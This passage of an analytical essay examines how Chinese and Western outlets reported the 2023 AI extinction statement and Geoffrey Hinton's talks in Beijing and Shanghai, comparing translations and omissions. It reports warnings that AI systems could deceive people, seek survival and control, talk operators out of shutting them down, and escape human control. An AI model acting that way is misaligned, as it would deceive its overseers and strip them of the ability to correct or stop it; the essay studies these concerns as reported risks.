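Fortune China printed two of these objections. Some experts thought talk of extinction was counterproductive while misinformation and bias were already doing damage. Others accused chief executives like Altman of using such talk to draw attention away from those problems. The critics are unnamed, and none is Chinese. The ChainCatcher brief and TechNode's report include no objections.

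Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that "societies can manage multiple risks at once". NPR (2023) reported that he also listed bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation as urgent. He thought it as reckless to attend only to present harms as to ignore them. His reply answers the complaint about attention well, at least if governments have the time and money for both, but it doesn't address the companies' motives. The list of signatories is a better defence on that point, since the first two were academics and Hinton had just given up his Google salary. The Chinese signatories in May were also academics, although Zhang's institute worked with Baidu's self-driving unit.

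Zeng's essay contains a different reply. If today's unintelligent systems could already threaten human survival, then the choice between present harms and extinction is partly false, because careless use of existing AI could lead to both. His opening paragraphs address another worry. He insisted several times that the statement's purpose was not to impede AI but to find a way to its "steady and healthy development". He evidently expected Global Times readers to object that the signatories wanted to hold the technology back, not that they were helping American companies.

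### What the signatures can show

The Center for AI Safety checked signatures by email or personal contact, so the list is good evidence that the signatories endorsed the statement. It is much weaker evidence of what else they believed. Columbia Journalism Review explained that the organisers kept the text short because the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat was or how to stop it. Zeng and Hinton are a clear example of such a disagreement.

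The list is even less useful for judging opinion in China, because it doesn't show who declined an invitation or who never heard of the statement. Three names could appear on it whether most AI researchers in China agreed with the statement or almost none did. The prominent names include no head of a Chinese AI company. These executives may have disagreed, been cautious, or not been invited because the organizers in San Francisco lacked their contact details.

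Some Western journalists overstated China's involvement. Yao (2023), in *China, the West's AI Adversary, Joins Call for AI Oversight*, reported that China had joined the statement, but the article names no Chinese signatory. Its evidence about China is Xi Jinping's national security meeting of 30 May, which was unrelated to the statement. Yao even noted that Xi's instructions were ostensibly about China's own security, not the world's.

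The three signatories mattered because of their standing, not their number. Zeng was one of seven experts on a government committee for AI governance, according to *AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, and Zhang led a large institute at one of the country's best universities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese concern about AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It says safety became a legitimate policy priority in China, though still below economic growth, because prominent Chinese figures signed the statement and attended the British government's AI summit that November. Zeng wrote that "perhaps only a minority have signed", and hoped that the rest would follow.

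## Hinton's closing talk in Beijing and the reports of it

Eleven days after the extinction statement came out, Hinton spoke directly to a Chinese audience, so Chinese reporters could cover his views without relying on an American newspaper. His host was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, or Zhiyuan, 智源), a non-profit research laboratory that holds a large conference every June.

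### The conference

The 2023 conference took place on 9 and 10 June in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) gives its nickname as the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television variety show that much of China watches at Lunar New Year. More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part, some online. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and Yu Yingjie, a deputy mayor of Beijing, spoke at the opening. BAAI also released Wu Dao 3.0, its new family of open-source models.

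The second day included an all-day forum on AI safety and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a preview for investors, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI as a morning speaker and Hinton as the closing speaker at 4:40 pm, with a live stream open to anyone on Weibo or WeChat. The sessions in between covered safety research on Chinese language models and the Chinese edition of Brian Christian's book on alignment.

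Altman spoke by video link, and Hinton must have too. *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (宋 and 陈, 2025), an article in a Chinese electronics trade newspaper, describes Hinton's speech in Shanghai two years later as his first appearance in China.

### The argument of "Two Paths to Intelligence"

Hinton had given a lecture with the same title in Cambridge on 25 May. Its abstract, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), sets out the argument in order.

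The argument starts with ordinary digital computers, which are built so precisely, and use so much power, that any two of them will run a program identically. The software therefore doesn't depend on a particular machine. A neural network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, hold everything it has learned. If a machine breaks, its owner can copy the weights to another one and lose nothing. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), the abstract of a lecture at MIT that November, calls such a model "immortal".

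People need that precision when they tell a computer exactly what to do, but a computer that learns could manage without it. Engineers could use cheap analog circuits, which compute with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, and let each network learn to exploit the quirks of its own chip. These circuits would need far less energy. Hinton calls this "mortal computation", because the weights would be useless on any other chip and the knowledge would die with the hardware. Brains work in much the same way, and Max Tegmark told the same conference that a brain runs on only 20 watts.

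Mortal computation needs its own learning method. The standard one, backpropagation, compares a network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. That calculation requires an exact description of what every layer did, which nobody has for a quirky analog chip. Hinton's alternative is the Forward-Forward algorithm, which Synced (2022) explained when he introduced it. The network processes real data and adjusts its weights to raise a "goodness" score in each layer, then processes fake data and adjusts them to lower the score. Each layer has its own target, so no error signal has to travel backwards. The algorithm did well on two standard collections of small images, but according to the Cambridge abstract, backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

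The other weakness of mortal computation is that knowledge is hard to transfer. An old analog machine can pass on its knowledge only if a younger one imitates its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Human teachers have the same problem. Digital copies of a model can avoid it by sharing changes to their weights. Suppose that *k* copies start with the same weights *w*, and each computes a change to the weights from different data, Δ₁ to Δₖ. If all the copies then change their weights to *w* + (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/*k*, each learns something from all *k* sets of data without having to imitate another's outputs. Hinton concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

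The point about sharing is hard to dispute. The last step is less certain, because copies can pool only what their data contains. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told the conference that text leaves out a large part of human knowledge. Knowing more also does not by itself make a machine dangerous. To show that it would be, Hinton needed something like the argument about subgoals that he had made at MIT Technology Review's event in May.

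### His warnings

Web searches found only one report of the Beijing talk, in Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), an English-language overview of the conference. It quotes his warnings at length. Hinton thought superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might arrive much sooner than he used to believe. He warned that bad actors would want to use it to manipulate voters and win wars.

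Hinton worried most that such systems would become extremely good at deceiving people, because anyone who can do that can get others to act for them. Somebody who wanted to "invade a building in Washington", he said, wouldn't need to go there, because they could persuade other people that invading it would save democracy. He was evidently thinking of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and he couldn't see how to prevent something similar.

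He did see a "fairly small advantage" in the fact that AI systems did not evolve. They may therefore lack the competitive, aggressive goals of hominids, and people might be able to give them ethical principles. But he was nervous because he knew of no case of something controlling a much more intelligent thing. He said he was old and hoped the young researchers listening would work out how to have superintelligence without letting it take control.

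By August 2025 Hinton had thought of a case. Fortune China (2025) reported that he told a conference in Las Vegas that a baby controls its mother, and that companies should therefore give AI systems maternal instincts. This proposal is in tension with his Beijing talk, where he took comfort from the fact that AI did not evolve, because evolution gave mothers those instincts.

### Synced's version of the talk

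Synced did not soften the warnings. The passage about the riot in Washington appears twice, apparently by mistake. Printing it posed no risk to a Chinese publisher, so it is little evidence that the editors were bold. But the article also includes the sentences about machines taking control, although elsewhere it reads like publicity for BAAI and it ends with a long account of Wu Dao 3.0.

The article also covers the technical half of the talk but omits the step that connects it to the warnings. In Hinton's argument, the weaknesses of mortal computation are what make digital systems look so strong. The article never mentions that digital copies can pool what they learn, or that mortal machines teach slowly. It quotes Hinton saying that mortal computation has "big disadvantages" but doesn't name any, and presents the idea as a promising way to run enormous networks on very little power. A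 reader would think Hinton had proposed an energy-saving technology and then become frightened of superintelligence for some other reason.

The wording isn't reliable either. Synced quotes Hinton as saying that bad actors want superintelligence for "manipulating electrodes". He evidently said "electorates", since he added that people were already doing it in the United States and many other places. A Chinese translator who trusted the text could easily have translated his warning about elections as one about brain implants. Synced also quotes Altman as calling for "API governance" and "API safety", where he must have said AGI, artificial general intelligence. These look like speech-recognition errors.

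The searches found no Chinese transcript or report of the talk, from BAAI or anyone else. Some very likely exist, given the live streams and Hinton's fame that spring, and they may be on WeChat. It is therefore unclear whether Chinese writers led with mortal computation or with the danger from AI.

*AI之父辛顿最新演讲* (2024), a blog post on a later version of the lecture, hints at one possibility. It goes through most of the slides from the version Hinton gave in Oxford in February 2024. The blogger mentions leaving out the sections on risks and threats "for various reasons", which could mean caution, lack of space or lack of interest. One blogger doesn't represent the Chinese press, but the post shows how easily the lecture splits in two, since the first half works on its own as a talk about computer science.

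### LeCun, Tegmark and Russell

Chinese outlets did report other speakers who discussed losing control of AI. The most direct example is *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), which the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn published on the day of Hinton's talk. Russell is a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yao (also known as Andrew Yao) is a Tsinghua computer scientist. The headline and opening put Yao first. He warned against assuming that machines are fair, because their owners may be using them to change other people's behaviour. He wanted agreement on how to govern AI before AGI arrived and an arms race began.

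In the article's last paragraph, Russell warned that people might lose control of the world and their own future, just as gorillas lost control of theirs because of humans. This is Hinton's point about unequal intelligence. The article survives in what appears to be a machine translation into English (Zhiyuan has become "Zhijing"), so the exact words are uncertain, but the gorilla comparison is unlikely to be a translation error. A Chinese business site could print the idea plainly, though it put misuse by the machines' owners first.

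LeCun was much less worried than Hinton or Russell. The Chinese technology site PingWest (品玩) published a full transcript of LeCun's talk in *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023). He argued that chatbots are unreliable because they write one word-piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and the errors are independent, an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent error rate, an answer of 100 pieces would be correct only about 37 per cent of the time. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that a system can't notice and correct a mistake.

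He proposed a different design, in which the system would predict the results of its possible actions and choose the ones with the lowest "cost". Engineers would build safety into the costs. He was confident that such systems would not want to take over the world. He compared the task to making a turbojet safe. Nobody could have explained how to do that in 1930, because nobody had invented the turbojet yet.

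Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's chief scientist for machine learning, asked what would happen if the cost module didn't work as specified. LeCun replied that it would need careful engineering, but that getting it wrong once would not let AI escape control. This assumes that people would get a second try, which Hinton doubted when he spoke of systems clever enough to deceive them. LeCun conceded that "of course we should be scared" if superintelligence turned out to be a language model of the existing kind, but he thought engineers would replace those models. Synced quoted his reassurance but left out the concession.

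PingWest's readers could find all this only if they read the English. The article begins with a short Chinese summary, which a note credits to ChatGPT, and the summary covers reasoning, planning and self-supervised learning but not control or safety. Somebody probably pasted in only the beginning of the text, rather than deliberately softening it, because everything in the summary comes from the first few minutes of LeCun's talk. The summary also omits Tegmark, whose transcript follows on the same page, and who told the audience that China had done more than Europe or the United States to regulate AI. A Chinese editor would have had no political reason to cut that.

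Tegmark's talk was called "Keep AI under control". He played a clip in which Hinton was asked whether people could keep self-improving computers under control and answered that nobody knew. Tegmark then showed the extinction statement and its list of signatories, and pointed out that prominent Chinese researchers had signed. He thought the danger gave the United States and China a reason to cooperate: "It doesn't matter if you're American or Chinese if you're extinct." Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, who questioned him on stage, ended by saying it was timely and necessary to put very powerful AI under control, a plainer statement than any his own institute quoted from him that month.

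Synced's account of Tegmark's talk covers only interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and makes him sound like an optimist. It leaves out the extinction statement and the clip of Hinton. But the same article includes Hinton's fears and Russell's warning that AI could destroy civilisation, so the editors had no rule against such warnings. They were probably summarising two days of talks in a hurry.

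### Altman and the vice minister

Altman told the forum that more powerful systems made global cooperation more important than ever, and that China should help shape the safeguards. Li put China's role in the headline of *OpenAI CEO*, an article for the Chinese technology news service JW Insights. Li quotes Altman as saying that China has some of the best AI talent in the world, and that alignment is so difficult that it "requires the best minds from around the world". Synced garbled the remark about talent, reporting that China has some of the best AI *systems*, and omitted the point about alignment.

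Li took the quotations from Bloomberg. Altman had addressed an audience in Beijing, but a Chinese news service still relied on an American agency to report the speech two days later. A talk given in China could reach Chinese readers as indirectly as the New York Times interview had.

Vice minister Wu instead used his speech to say that ChatGPT was leading a new industrial revolution. He expected it to change the division of labour in creative and intellectual work, remake search engines and advertising, and lower production costs. He said countries with strong computing power, algorithms and data would have an advantage. National Business Daily reported the speech on 9 June, and CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* gives the Chinese text with an English translation.

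Wu also talked about superintelligence, but in a very different tone from Hinton's. In the English translation by CSIS, new forms of intelligence will create value "but also" become more disruptive, which sounds like a mild caution. The Chinese sentence has no "but". It uses 有望, a word for things people hope will happen, and lists value and disruptive significance (颠覆意义) side by side as two attractions. The translation makes Wu sound a little more worried than he was. He ended by mentioning the "opportunities and challenges" of general AI and calling for international cooperation, but the newspaper does not report him naming any dangers. He may have named some in parts of the speech that it left out. That November he led China's delegation to the British government's AI summit.

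### Shanghai, July 2025

Several of the Beijing speakers continued to work together. Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the October 2023 meeting in England with Yoshua Bengio, and Tsinghua AIR lists Tegmark and BAAI's adviser Zhang Hongjiang among the signatories of the meeting's declaration on uncontrolled AI. Hinton joined the fourth meeting in the series, in Shanghai in July 2025, and signed its statement.

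He then gave a keynote speech at the World AI Conference there on 26 July, reusing the title of his MIT lecture, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" The setting was much grander than in Beijing. Premier Li Qiang spoke the same day and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to Geopolitechs (2025).

This time the reports include his argument about subgoals. In *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, written for the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, Jin and Qian (2025) quote him as saying that AI agents will want to survive and to gain more control. He said people could not simply switch them off, because the agents would talk the operators out of it as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old. He compared humanity to someone with a tiger cub as a pet, who must either train it never to attack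 or get rid of it, and said that getting rid of AI was not possible.

Jin and Qian put the risk of takeover in the headline. A TMTPost report describes the risk equally frankly and repeats Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will contribute to human extinction within 30 years. The two reports are probably not independent, since both give the wrong year, 2019, for his Turing Award and end with very similar background paragraphs. Both are in English, so they show what Chinese outlets told foreigners.

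The Chinese article by 宋 and 陈 has a different order. It first presents Hinton as a historian of AI, contrasting the researchers who based intelligence on logic with those who based it on learning, and then gives his comparison of words in a language model to Lego bricks. His warning comes in the third and last part, under the heading "AI向善，合作共赢" ("AI for good, win-win cooperation"). There the article states bluntly that general AI may go out of control (失控) and could bring disaster. The order is weak evidence that the article softened the warning, because it covers an industry conference and moves from AI's past to its present and future, so a warning about the future naturally comes last.

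宋 and 陈 also report Hinton's proposed solution, an international community of national AI safety institutes and research networks that would develop benevolent AI with no wish to take control from people. He added that people teach children to be clever in different ways but all want them to be good. He told Jin and Qian that countries would gladly share a way to prevent a takeover, because none of them wants one. TMTPost also reports that he wanted to separate research on making AI cleverer from research on making it cooperative. A government could then share its safety methods and keep the secrets of its best models. The remark about children hints at this separation, but 宋 and 陈 don't state it explicitly.

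Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the Global Times, explained the difference between digital and biological intelligence for general readers. It repeated Hinton's remark in Oxford that people probably could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. Liu Shaoshan, an expert at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, told the site that digital intelligence is fast, tireless and easy to copy, but has no consciousness and no mature way of evolving by itself. Liu treated easy copying as a practical advantage, while Hinton saw it as the main reason to expect machines to overtake people. The article comes close to Hinton's reasoning when it borrows his comparison with a doctor who has seen 100 million patients instead of 1,000.
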